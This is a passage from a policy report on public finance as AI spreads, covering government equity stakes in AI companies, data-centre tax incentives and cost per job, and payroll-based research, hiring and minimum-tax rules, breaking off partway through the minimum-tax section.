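Shares in a company still have value when a tax on its profits raises nothing. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, loses money for four years and then earns $40 billion a year, which it pays out in full after tax. The government taxes profits at 21% and owns 10% of the shares.

| | 21% tax on profits | 10% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 4 | $0 | No dividends, but shares worth about $50 billion |
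| Each later year | $8.4 billion, once the company has used up its past losses | About $3.2 billion in dividends |
| If the company fails in Year 4 | $0 | $0, unless the government sold earlier |

During the first four years, the government can spend its $50 billion only by selling the shares or borrowing against them. If it borrows and the company fails, the government still has to repay the debt.

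OpenAI's position is similar. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was worth $500 billion but did not expect a profit until 2030. A funding round in March valued it at $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Ignoring dilution from any new shares, a 5% stake would have risen from $25 billion to about $42.6 billion, while a profits tax would have collected nothing.

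Over the whole life of an investment, taxing a company's profits can differ little from owning shares in it. If the company can deduct the full cost of the investment immediately, a 21% profits tax works much as if the government had bought a 21% non-voting stake. A tax paid in shares also takes part of the value that owners have already built up, and the government contributes nothing to the cost of building it.

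### Smaller stakes, contributions and promises

Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that Sanders's bill took up their earlier academic framework. Their own version, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, is more moderate and would not give the government a controlling stake. It leaves the rate to Congress, which would have to weigh public influence and compensation for workers and creators against the loss of private investment.

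They describe three forms the payment could take. A company could issue the same kinds of shares it already has, which is simple but also gives the public a stake in its unrelated businesses. It could put its AI business into a separate entity and give the public part of that entity, but without other outside shareholders watching, the company could more easily shift value out of it. Or Congress could design a new type of share with fixed rights to profits, votes and board seats. Sanders chose the first form and added the compulsory split to keep unrelated businesses out of the public's stake.

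Bearer-Friend and Polcz also consider giving shares directly to the public. People would see the benefit clearly, but millions of small shareholders would have little influence over the companies. A public fund could vote as a single large investor and borrow against its shares when it needed cash.

Senator Mark Kelly's original plan involved no shares. It dates from September 2025 (Axios, *Mark Kelly*, 2025), a year before he introduced his tax bill. *AI for America* proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" for apprenticeships, retraining, more generous unemployment insurance and energy infrastructure. Companies might pay in according to their use of power, water and land, their profits from AI advertising tools, or windfall revenue, but Kelly set no rate. Charges for power or water would raise money even from companies that make no profit, but they would not rise with a company's value, so they would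 offer less insurance against a collapse in wages than shares would.

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. If a clause covered 20% of annual profit above $500 billion, a company that earned $600 billion would owe $20 billion, and one that earned $100 billion would owe nothing. Companies can agree to this at little expected cost because they may never have to pay. For the same reason, a clause would do little for a government whose revenue from wage taxes was falling while AI profits were large but below the threshold.

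OpenAI has suggested giving up shares now. Under its plan, each leading American AI company would put 5% of its shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's state fund, according to CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's $42.6 billion contribution would give each American about $6 a year. If every company that Sanders's bill covers gave 5% of its shares, each American would get about $100 a year.

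In July, the talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably have needed an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) observes that giving away a small slice before a stock market listing costs relatively little and earns political goodwill. A gift also lets the company decide how large the public's stake is.

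### What Norway and Alaska get from their funds

Norway shows how much a state can gain from owning shares. The government saves its oil and gas income in a fund worth about $2 trillion, which owns small stakes in thousands of companies around the world. Its budget rule allows it to spend about 3% of the fund in an average year, which is about $60 billion, or more than $10,000 per Norwegian. This covers roughly a quarter of the government's budget, but Norway still taxes wages and charges 25% VAT.

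At Norway's 3% withdrawal rate, the United States would need a $60 trillion fund to replace the $1.8 trillion it collects in payroll tax each year. Sanders's $7 trillion fund would provide $210 billion a year.

Alaska divides its fund's income between the state budget and a yearly payment to residents. The state has no income tax on wages and no statewide sales tax, so the two uses compete. Sanders's bill lists the recent payments: $3,284 per person in 2022, which included a one-off sum for energy costs, then $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Much of this variation is political, because legislators can set a smaller payment when they need money for schools and other services. Congress would face the same choice if it used AI dividends both to send cheques and to replace lost payroll tax revenue.

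Alaska limits its yearly withdrawal to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. Sanders's bill uses the average over a single year, so its payouts would follow share prices much more closely. If AI share prices halved and stayed there for a full year, the maximum payout would fall from $350 billion to $175 billion. Under a five-year average that included four years at the old price, it would fall only to $315 billion.

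Sanders's fund would also hold only shares in AI companies, whereas both existing funds spread their money across many industries. His office says that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the yearly payment would still lose income.

Sanders's proposal also differs from the Norwegian and Alaskan funds, which invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from the public's work. That is a reason for some form of compensation, but not for setting it at half of each company, or for taking as large a share from a chipmaker as from a company that trained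 on people's books. A government could instead buy shares on the market, as Norway does, but it would have to pay for them.

### Challenges in court and the price of private shares

The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair market value for property it takes for public use, but not for taxes it collects. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to sue on this ground. They reply that new shares only dilute the value of the old ones, and that in 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax payable in oyster shells. They think the biggest hurdle is that courts distinguish between money, which a government may tax, and a specific asset, which it may have to pay for. Publicly traded shares are close to cash, though no court has tested this argument. It is weaker for shares in private companies, which are harder to sell.

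Opponents could also call it a "direct tax", which Congress must divide among the states in proportion to their population. That would be impractical for a tax on a few companies concentrated in California. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the scope of this rule is uncertain, but concede that the tax's economic effect would probably resemble that of a property tax.

Paying in shares avoids a common problem with wealth taxes, because the government does not need to know what a private company is worth to take half of its shares. It needs a value only to work out the yearly payout, and the bill lets the Treasury base that value on the latest sale of shares, an appraisal or another reasonable method. A few investors paying a high price in one funding round could therefore raise the limit on public spending without giving the fund any more cash.

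### A government that profits from what it regulates

DeHaven argues that a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them, since it also buys from them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Axios raises the same concern about OpenAI's 5% offer, because the White House was then deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* warns that officials might protect AI profits, particularly if the government owned part of OpenAI but not of its competitors.

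Sanders's bill deals with favouritism between large companies by taking a half stake in each. It also bars the commission from coordinating competitors and requires it to publish its votes every quarter. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that directors see a company's plans earlier than a regulator would. But the government would still gain from protecting the large companies as a group against smaller or foreign rivals, in which it had no stake. Income from companies could also make a government less answerable to the people it taxes.

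A second worry is that investors would expect the government to take shares again. Windfall Trust warns that they might leave first, and critics told The Center Square that the tax would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still treat a company as American if it moved its legal home but kept the same owners, or if its managers and a substantial part of its business stayed in the United States. That would not stop new companies from starting elsewhere. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that investment would fall, but they expect AI to be lucrative enough to withstand the tax. This is hard to believe for a young company that needs to raise money often, given the 50% rate and the extra charge on every new share.

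### When the gains go to someone else

Shares in AI companies insure a government only if those companies earn the money that workers lose. Replacing the $100,000 worker in the example saved $77,650. If an American AI supplier raised its fee to take all of that saving, it would pay $16,300 in corporate tax. If it then paid out the rest as dividends, Sanders's fund would receive about $30,700. Together these come to $47,000, well above the $28,500 the worker's job used to provide.

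If the employer kept the saving, the fund would get none of it, because an ordinary insurer or law firm is not an AI company. The fund would also get nothing if competition forced the employer to pass the saving on to customers. Windfall Trust notes that much of the benefit of digital technology has gone to consumers in this way. A fund that owned shares across the whole stock market would capture some of the employer's gain, but only a tax on spending would capture any of the customers' gain.

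Most countries have no leading AI company whose shares they could tax. The Greek or Kenyan government could buy shares in American AI companies with its own money, but Sanders's fund would pay nothing to displaced workers in Greece or Kenya, even if American companies earned much of their profit in those countries.

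## Subsidies paid per job and the data centres that create few

When employers need fewer people, taxes on wages bring in less. A government may also keep paying a job subsidy in full to a company that hires almost nobody. The clearest example is the data centre, a building full of computers that a few dozen people can run. Forty American states offer subsidies or tax breaks for data centres, according to Tech Brew's *The data center pitch vs. the numbers*, and most require the company to create some jobs.

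### How a local incentive deal works

A company that wants to build asks the state or a local development agency for a tax break, and promises investment and jobs in return. The agency estimates what the project would bring to the area, and the two sides sign an agreement. Local governments often reduce the property tax on the site for a number of years, which they call an abatement. Data centres usually gain more from an exemption from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and generators. Owners replace their servers every three to five years, so the exemption keeps saving them money long after construction ends.

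Georgia's exemption has most of the usual conditions, according to *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025). In a county with more than 50,000 people, a data centre must invest at least $250 million within seven years and create 25 "quality jobs". In a county with fewer than 30,000 people, $25 million and five jobs are enough. A quality job is a new position of at least 30 hours a week that pays at least 110% of the county's average wage. In rural Madison County that meant $775 a week at 2020 wages, so five such jobs would add about $200,000 a year to local pay. The state can demand a bond of up to $20 million, which the company loses if it misses the investment target but not if it misses the jobs target.

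The number of jobs each project must create ranges from five to 100 across the country. Virginia, the largest data-centre market, generally requires $150 million of investment and 50 new jobs that pay one and a half times the average local wage.

Governments often do little to check the job numbers that companies report. Virginia collects yearly figures from data-centre operators, but neither its tax department nor its development agency verifies them independently. Most agreements have a "clawback" clause, which requires a company that breaks its promise to repay the money. Boring's *Fifty-Seven Jobs*, an article for a property broker, found no confirmed case of a government recovering a disclosed sum from a data centre this way.

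In 2015 Michigan exempted data centres from sales tax to attract Switch, a company that claimed it would create 1,000 jobs in Grand Rapids. The exemption was to end unless data centres created 400 jobs in total by 2022 and 1,000 by 2026. *Michigan Offers Handouts for Data Centers Promising Jobs. Will Those Jobs Come?* (Kim and Anwar, 2025) reports that Switch had created only 26 jobs by a 2022 deadline, with a median wage of around $38,000, and that no state audit had checked the total. The exemption still continued, and in 2024 lawmakers extended it to 2050 and opened it to data centres that technology companies build for their own use.

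### Why cost per job gives strange answers

In 2024 the development agency of Rockland County, New York, approved a tax break of nearly $77 million for JPMorganChase to expand a data centre. The bank promised one permanent job. Nobody came to the public hearing, and officials closed it after 20 minutes, according to *This Data Center Is Getting a $77 Million Tax Break* (Kinniburgh, 2026). The data centre will serve the bank's trading and cybersecurity as well as AI.

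The size of the tax break had nothing to do with the number of workers. JPMorganChase planned to buy $916 million of computers and equipment, according to Reinvent Albany's *NY Taxpayers Spend $77M for One JP Morgan Data Center Job*, and state and local sales tax at a combined 8.375% would have come to $76.7 million. If the bank had promised two jobs, the cost per promised job would have halved to about $38 million, although the county would have gained only one more salary. For any sales tax exemption, the calculation is:

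cost per job = tax rate × equipment bought per job

The subsidy per job mostly reflects how much equipment each worker has. Ohio gave Ark Data Centers a $4.5 million tax break on a $136 million expansion that will create ten jobs, or $450,000 per promised job. In *You'll Choke When You Hear How Many Full-Time Jobs*, Wilkins compares the expansion with a $120 million car-industry plant in South Carolina that will employ nearly 400 people. If that plant received a subsidy worth the same share of its investment, it would get about $4 million, or $10,000 per job. Ark's subsidy per job would be 45 times as large, even though both companies would receive the same amount per dollar invested.

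The cost per job also depends on which spending is counted. Michigan awarded $100 million to a computing centre that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan to build, with 200 promised jobs. The grant alone comes to $500,000 per job. Kim and Anwar divide the whole $1.2 billion of public investment by the 200 jobs and get $6 million per job, but this treats the entire cost of a public supercomputer as a job subsidy. At the meeting where it approved the grant, the state also approved $27.7 million for Detroit Diesel to create up to 436 jobs, or about $63,500 per job.

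Steven Porath, who runs the Rockland agency, calls cost per job "outdated". He told Kinniburgh that the JPMorganChase project would also create more than 1,400 temporary construction jobs and bring the county over $100 million in economic benefits. If the construction jobs lasted two years each, the tax break would come to about $27,000 per year of work, which looks far more reasonable. However, the agency is not neutral, because it earns a commission on the tax it waives. Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, calculates that the commission from this deal alone will cover more than two years of the agency's running costs. The jobs and benefits also count in the subsidy's favour only if the bank needed it to expand on a site it already used.

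### Jobs promised, created and caused

A data centre can end up employing more or fewer people than its subsidy agreement promised. JPMorganChase promised five jobs at its first data centre in Rockland County and later reported 25. By 2024 it had received $36.7 million in tax breaks, or about $1.5 million per reported job. Neither the promised nor the reported figure measures how many jobs exist in the area only because of the subsidy.

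Suppose a state gives a company $50 million and the company creates 100 jobs. The cost is $500,000 per job. Now suppose the state makes eight such deals, and seven of the companies would have come anyway. The state has spent $400 million and the companies have created 800 jobs, but the subsidies caused only 100 of them, at $4 million each.

One in eight is a typical estimate. The Upjohn Institute, a Michigan research centre, concluded in 2018 that companies would have made the same choice without the incentive 75% to 98% of the time, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). The median of the 34 estimates behind that range was 12.7% of decisions changed, according to AIER's *Plan of Record*, a research outline. Studies of data centres in particular have used much higher shares, which change the answer enormously:

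| Share of projects that depended on the subsidy | Jobs caused per 100 created | Cost per job caused |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, Virginia's official assumption | 90 | $556,000 |
| 30%, Georgia's 2025 estimate | 30 | $1.7 million |
| 12.5%, or one in eight | 12.5 | $4 million |
| 2%, the lowest Upjohn figure | 2 | $25 million |

These figures apply to cash grants. With a tax exemption, the state gives up nothing on a project that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because it would have collected no tax from that project anyway. In the example of eight deals, the state would lose $350 million rather than $400 million, or $3.5 million per job caused. But a job that a subsidy brings to one state may be a job that another state loses, so the deal may create no jobs for the country as a whole.

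### What Georgia's audit found

Georgia's auditor publicly mixed up these job counts. Justice and Shepherd, who evaluated the exemption for the state at the University of Georgia, estimated that 1,873 people had permanent jobs in Georgia's data centres in 2025. Using an economic model, they added 1,815 jobs at suppliers and 1,783 at shops and other businesses where the workers spend their pay, for a total of 5,471 jobs connected with running data centres.

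They then estimated that the exemption accounted for 30% of Georgia's data-centre activity. Their statistical model used data on data centres across the country and allowed for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. The university's 2022 evaluation had assumed 90%, a figure taken from Virginia because few companies had yet used Georgia's scheme.

In its first summary, the state auditor credited the exemption with all 5,471 operations jobs and 28,350 construction-related jobs. In January 2026 the auditor cut these figures to 1,641 and 8,505. Capitol Beat (2026) reported that the state gave no explanation for the error. The new figures are exactly 30% of the old ones, so the first summary evidently left out the adjustment. Only about 560 of the 1,641 operations jobs are inside data centres.

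The exemption cost the state $474.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the revised summary, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). Its figure of $42,646 per job subtracts the extra tax the state collected and includes jobs in construction and at suppliers. Dividing the $474.2 million by the 1,641 operations jobs it caused gives about $289,000 per job, and dividing by the 560 jobs in data centres gives nearly $850,000. These figures cover a single year, whereas JPMorganChase's $77 million covers its whole deal.

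In return, the state collected an extra $41.5 million in tax. The summary gives this as a return of 4%, but its own amounts work out to nearly 9%. Justice and Shepherd also calculated that if Georgia had collected the $474.2 million and spent it on schools, health care and other services, it would have supported 10,371 jobs, slightly more than the 10,146 that resulted from the exemption. The exemption produced more economic output, at $2.86 for each dollar forgone compared with $1.32 from public services. Most of the exemption's output came from construction, so Georgia would lose much of it if companies stopped building.

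### Virginia's two answers

Data-centre operators in Virginia saved $1.94 billion in state and local sales tax in fiscal 2025 and reported 1,610 new jobs, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The tax savings came to about $1.2 million per job created that year, or $207,000 for each of the 9,395 people the operators employed.

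The department nevertheless estimates that the exemption brings in $1.70 of tax for every dollar it costs. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which reviews programmes for Virginia's legislature, estimated a return of 48 cents. The two largely agree about the state's own revenue. The department expects $1.72 billion of state tax over several years in return for $3.23 billion of exemptions in fiscal 2024 and 2025, or 53 cents per dollar. It expects another $3.63 billion to go to cities and counties, mostly as property tax.

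Whether the exemption pays for itself depends on how much of the investment would have come anyway. The department assumes that 90% would have gone elsewhere, a figure from a 2019 JLARC review. With the exemption, the state and its localities collect $5.3 billion of tax. Without it, they would have collected about $0.9 billion on the department's assumption. If all of the investment had come anyway, they would have collected $8.6 billion, including the $3.2 billion they waived. The exemption therefore loses money if more than about 62% of the investment would have come without it. At Georgia's estimate of 70%, Virginia and its localities would have collected $6.0 billion without the exemption, so it would have cost them about $0.7 billion.

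Buildings can last longer than the five years the department uses for each group of investments, so the department may underestimate the property tax. But 90% looks too high for a place where the industry already has its suppliers, skilled workers and fibre-optic cables. Justice and Shepherd cite northern Virginia as a market that grows quickly once these are in place.

### What data centres do for local employment

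Whether a data centre brings jobs to an area is a separate question from whether a subsidy attracted it. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) compiles opening dates for about 770 facilities and studies 93 counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. It compares each county with a "synthetic control", a mix of counties without a large data centre, weighted so that its employment followed the same path as the county's beforehand. After six years, private employment was 4 to 5% higher than in the control, or roughly 4,400 jobs in the median county, and average weekly pay was about 3% higher.

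Bahar and Wright have since revised these results sharply. Their new study, summarised in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, covers about 1,500 facilities and compares their locations with places where companies announced 52 data centres and then cancelled them. This is a better test because companies had chosen both groups of places for their land, power and recent growth. Over the first decade, employment rose 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, but from a small base, so the gains in a typical county amount to roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, and house prices rose 2 to 5%.

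*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) reports larger effects. The two Georgia Tech researchers compared counties that gained their first data centre with similar counties that had none, before and after the opening. Employment rose 0.9% in the first three years and about 3.5% in the longer term, and wages eventually rose 5%. Metropolitan counties, where employment rose 4.1%, got almost all of the benefit because they already had contractors, suppliers and skilled workers nearby. Rural counties had no measurable gain in jobs, though Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* mentions a small fall in their unemployment rates. Electricity prices rose by about 5% where the researchers could isolate the effect.

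*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also finds lasting gains in employment, as well as higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices. An earlier study of Texas, cited by Bahar and Wright, found no measurable effect on total employment. The evidence favours a modest local gain. Yue and Zeng's larger estimate may partly reflect growth that was already under way, since they did not use cancelled projects as a comparison.

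None of these studies measures how many jobs the subsidies created. If a data centre brings 150 jobs to a county and there was a 30% chance the subsidy decided its location, the subsidy created 45 jobs on average.

### Tighten the job test, replace it or end the subsidy

A bill from New York lawmakers Rachel May and Anna Kelles would cap local agencies' subsidies at $500,000 per job and bar them from subsidising projects that use more than 100 megawatts of power. Under the cap, JPMorganChase could have received only $500,000 for its one job. A per-job cap makes sense for agencies that state law set up to promote employment. The AI Now Institute's *Provide High-Quality, Stable, and Local Jobs* proposes adding conditions on the jobs themselves, including a living wage, health insurance and equal pay for contractors.

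A cap is easy to enforce and would prevent the most extreme deals. But it would have allowed Ark's $450,000 per job in Ohio, and it would not stop agencies from paying for jobs that would have existed anyway. It would also deny a large subsidy to a data centre that employs few people but pays a lot of local tax.

Porath and others would judge projects by their wider effects on the local economy. There are several things a state could measure instead of jobs:

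- **Investment.** Many states already have a minimum, which they can check against invoices. However, most of the money goes on servers that companies import, so it does little for local suppliers. Justice and Shepherd suggest requiring more spending on activities that benefit Georgia's own economy.
- **Wages.** Ohio's exemption has a payroll threshold alongside its investment threshold, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). This gives more weight to well-paid jobs, but a highly automated data centre still has a small payroll.
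- **Local tax paid.** Justice and Shepherd's study describes a typical three-building complex near Atlanta worth more than $2 billion. It would owe $33.6 million in property tax, of which local governments would waive $5.9 million and collect $27.8 million.
- **Power supplied.** A state could require a company to build its own generation or pay for the grid connections it needs. This would protect other customers from higher bills, whatever the number of jobs.

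Local tax is the most promising of these for a government that mainly wants revenue, because it measures money the public receives. It works only if officials value the buildings and equipment properly. Critics have accused Fulton County, which includes much of Atlanta, of undervaluing data centres.

The case for ending the subsidies is strongest for the largest companies. In counties with data centres built by firms such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment, according to Bahar and Wright's newer study. These firms choose sites for their power, land and fibre. Microsoft announced in January 2026 that it would stop seeking local tax breaks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In counties whose data centres rent out space to other companies, incentives equal 62% of investment and so may influence projects more, but these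 data centres bring fewer jobs.

A state that ends its exemption alone may lose projects to its neighbours, as business groups and labour unions in Ohio warned when the governor paused the state's tax break. Another argument for the exemption is that sales tax on servers is a tax on a business input. Economists who oppose token taxes for that reason would exempt servers even if a data centre employed nobody. But they would exempt inputs for every business, whereas most data-centre exemptions go only to companies that can invest tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

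### Which states changed their rules in 2025 and 2026

At least 25 states considered bills to repeal or restrict data-centre subsidies in their 2026 sessions, and eight passed them, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Only Maine repealed all the tax subsidies available to data centres. Arizona suspended its sales tax exemption until June 2029, MultiState reports. Washington ended its exemption for urban data centres that qualify by refurbishing existing buildings, according to Thomson Reuters' *Multistate monitor states diverge on data center tax incentives*. Minnesota began charging sales tax on data centres' electricity, which is expected to bring in $140 million over four years, according to E&E News' *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts*.

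Governors in Ohio, Illinois and Massachusetts paused their data-centre incentives, while Nebraska's governor excluded data centres from the state's main business incentive scheme. Ohio's exemption cost nearly $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with the $136 million the state had predicted, according to 560 The Answer's *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure*. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker acted because lawmakers had not raised electricity rates for data centres. Insurance Journal's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026) reports his complaint that data centres were "asking just too much for too little in return", for which his examples were electricity and clean water rather than jobs.

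Since August 2025, Florida's tax exemption has covered only data centres with at least 100 megawatts of computing load, and it generally has no job requirement. This favours the biggest companies, which are the least likely to need a subsidy. New York's bill uses the same threshold to exclude large projects.

*Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) explains that Virginia kept its exemption and its job requirement but added a tax on the electricity that data centres use. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. A data centre that used 100 megawatts around the clock would pay about $9.6 million a year, regardless of how many people it employed. The state will collect no more than $600 million a year, less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. Data centres would reach that limit at about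 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and any further use would bring in no extra tax. A legislative committee must recommend by 15 December 2026 whether Virginia should find other ways to raise money from the industry.

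## Payroll as the measure in research credits, hiring credits and minimum taxes

National governments also use employees as evidence of business activity. They refund part of what companies spend on researchers, pay employers to add staff, and tax multinational companies more lightly in countries where they have employees and equipment. Wages measure that activity less well when a company expands its research or sales by buying AI services instead of hiring.

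### The US research credit

Congress created the research credit in 1981, when it feared American industry was losing ground to Japan and West Germany. A company first adds up its qualifying costs. The statute lists wages, supplies and payments to use someone else's computers. Servers the company buys for itself do not count. Wages count for researchers and for people who directly supervise or support them. Payments to outside research contractors count at 65%, according to The Tax Adviser, an accounting magazine.

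Many companies then use a simplified formula:

credit = 14% × (this year's qualifying costs − half the yearly average for the previous three years)

A laboratory that spends $1 million on researchers every year gets 14% of $500,000, or $70,000 a year.

If the laboratory spends the $1 million on AI services instead, it has no research wages to claim. The statute does not mention AI, but the services might count as rented computers. Under Treasury regulations from 1989, someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be its primary user. In The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, tax specialists at KPMG explain that these conditions suited the mainframes of the time, which many customers shared. The Treasury has never revised them or defined "primary user". To prove it was not the primary user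 of a cloud server, a company might have to ask the provider which machines it had used.

A laboratory that sends questions to a model on a provider's shared servers would probably meet all three conditions, since it is one customer among thousands. If it reserved a cluster of AI chips for a year, it would probably fail the third. If it ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would fail the first two. So the laboratories that rely most on AI may be the least likely to get the credit. The tax authority could also treat the AI provider as a research contractor, in which case $650,000 would count and the yearly credit would be $45,500. But an ordinary AI subscription is not much like a research contract.

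### Cloud costs in Britain and research staff in China

The main British research credit is 20% of all qualifying costs, so a company does not have to subtract its past spending. Companies can include cloud computing and data licences for accounting periods that start on or after 1 April 2023, according to *Research and Development (R&D) tax reliefs* (2023), guidance from HMRC, the UK tax authority. The computing and data must be used for work that directly helps to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. HMRC's definition of cloud computing covers remote hardware, data storage, operating systems and software platforms. It does not name AI models, though a model that runs on a provider's servers appears to fit.

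| How a laboratory spends $1 million a year | US credit | UK credit |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' wages | $70,000 | $200,000 |
| AI services on shared servers | $70,000, if they count as rented computers | $200,000, if they count as cloud computing |
| AI services on servers reserved for the laboratory | Probably $0 | $200,000, if they count as cloud computing |
| Buying its own AI servers | $0 | $0 |

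These amounts are before the tax that both countries in effect charge on the credit. Companies can also deduct the cost of their own servers under other rules.

The British rules still favour people over software in one respect. Recruiting research staff can qualify as an indirect research activity, so some of the recruiters' pay can count towards the credit, but the cloud software they use does not. A company that replaced its recruiters with an AI service would therefore lose that part of its claim.

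When a company uses a cloud service for several purposes, HMRC accepts any reasonable way of dividing the cost. If 60% of the laboratory's $1 million went on research and the rest on marketing, its credit would be $120,000. HMRC suggests staff hours, numbers of licences or data storage as possible measures. Staff hours would be a poor measure for AI agents that run unattended. The provider's usage records would be better if the laboratory kept its research and marketing accounts separate.

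China counts researchers as well as research spending when it grants companies high-tech status, which lowers their corporate income tax rate from the standard 25% to 15%. Under rules from 2016, at least 10% of a company's staff must work on research and related technical activities. The company must also meet minimum levels of research spending and of income from high-tech products.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of them researchers, and earns a taxable profit of 100 million yuan a year. Its status cuts its annual tax by 10 million yuan. If AI replaces 40 of the researchers, they fall to 6.25% of the remaining staff and the company loses its status, even if it does more research than before. If AI replaces 400 clerks instead, the researchers' share rises to 16.7%. The company could then replace 44 researchers as well and still qualify. The test therefore gives a company little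 reason to keep its researchers if it can automate other jobs first.

### Paying employers to add staff

In August 2025, India launched a large hiring subsidy, the Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana. Employers receive up to ₹3,000 a month, a little over $30, for each additional employee, according to PMIndia's *PM to disburse incentives worth around ₹2,400 crore* (2026). The payments last two years, or four in manufacturing. Workers who join the formal sector for the first time can also receive a month's pay, up to ₹15,000, in two instalments.

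The Employees' Provident Fund Organisation (EPFO), which runs the compulsory retirement savings scheme, checks the numbers using the return that employers file each month with their contributions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana*. Every new worker needs an account tied to a biometric identity number. Under the *Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana Guidelines* (2025), a month counts only once the employer has filed that month's return. EPFO says that, to qualify, new staff can earn no more than ₹100,000 a month and the employer must stay above its earlier staff level for at least six months.

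A factory with 200 employees that adds 20 people on ₹25,000 a month would receive ₹60,000 a month, or ₹2.88 million over four years. It would receive nothing if it hired 20 people while 20 others left, or if it doubled its output with robots and kept its staff at 200. A company that had replaced 50 clerks with AI and then hired 30 technicians would get nothing, because it would still have fewer employees than it started with.

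By the government's count, the scheme had helped 1.5 million people into work by June 2026, and the prime minister was about to pay out roughly ₹24 billion. Measuring from a starting level stops employers from claiming for jobs they already had, but they can still claim for jobs they would have added anyway.

South Korea's integrated employment tax credit, introduced in 2023, is based on the increase in a company's regular employees over the previous year. Under the original rules, a small company outside the Seoul region could claim 9.5 million won a year for each additional worker, or 15.5 million won if the worker was young, for up to three years. Large companies could claim a smaller credit, and only for young workers and certain other groups. The count excludes people for whom the company has no record of withheld income tax or social contributions. A company that grew without adding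 regular employees received no credit, and one that later cut its staff could lose the credit and have to repay part of it.

European Union rules make it easier for companies that hire few people to qualify for subsidies. Member states need the European Commission's approval for many subsidies, including large regional grants. The Commission's *Guidelines on Regional State Aid* (2023) allow a government to base a grant on the cost of an investment, on two years of wages and compulsory social contributions for the jobs the investment creates, or on a combination of the two that doesn't exceed the higher amount. When a government uses wages, the company must fill each post within three years of completing the investment and keep it for five years, or three if the company is small or medium-sized.

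If a region may cover 20% of eligible costs, a call centre with 400 new jobs at €50,000 each could receive €8 million, based on €40 million of wages over two years. An automated warehouse that cost €40 million and employed 30 people at the same pay could also receive €8 million by claiming for the building and equipment, but only €600,000 by claiming for wages. The Commission calls direct jobs "an important indicator" of a large project's regional benefit, but governments can also point to training, local suppliers and new technology. A company that grows without hiring can therefore get a grant if it invests in the region, but it has little to claim for if it grows by subscribing to AI services.

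The European Commission is also rewriting the regulation that lets governments grant many kinds of aid without its prior approval. It planned to adopt the new version by the end of 2026 and apply it from 1 January 2027. The draft no longer requires governments to evaluate schemes that cost more than €150 million a year, as Phedon Nicolaides explains in Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*. Without those evaluations, it would be harder to tell how many of the promised jobs depended on the aid.

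### Paying employers to keep and retrain staff

Most hiring credits do not help a worker whose employer is considering replacing them. OpenAI's wage-linked incentives would help such workers. PQ Magazine reports that OpenAI compares the incentives to existing ones for research, but the company has not said which wages would count or what the rate would be.

Suppose a company with 1,000 workers, each paid $60,000 a year, plans to replace 50 of them with AI. Even if a 5% credit on the wages of everyone it keeps saved all 50 jobs, the credit would cost the government $3 million a year, or $60,000 per job saved, which is as much as each worker's entire salary. It would probably save fewer jobs, because $3,000 per worker is small compared with what a company can save by switching to AI.

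A credit only for retrained workers would cost less and resemble the research credit more closely. The company would have to show who had trained, for how long and for what new job. Employers could relabel ordinary instruction as retraining, much as they might relabel routine software work as research. Muresianu proposes a simpler change, raising the cap on what businesses can deduct for training workers. That would help companies that want to retrain people but would not pay companies to keep anyone.

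### How payroll lowers the global minimum tax

The global minimum tax also relies on payroll, although it has nothing to do with hiring. It applies to multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. When a group pays less than 15% tax on its profit in a country, a government can charge a top-up tax. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021) contains the model rules, which exclude some profit if the group has real operations there:

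top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − exclusion)

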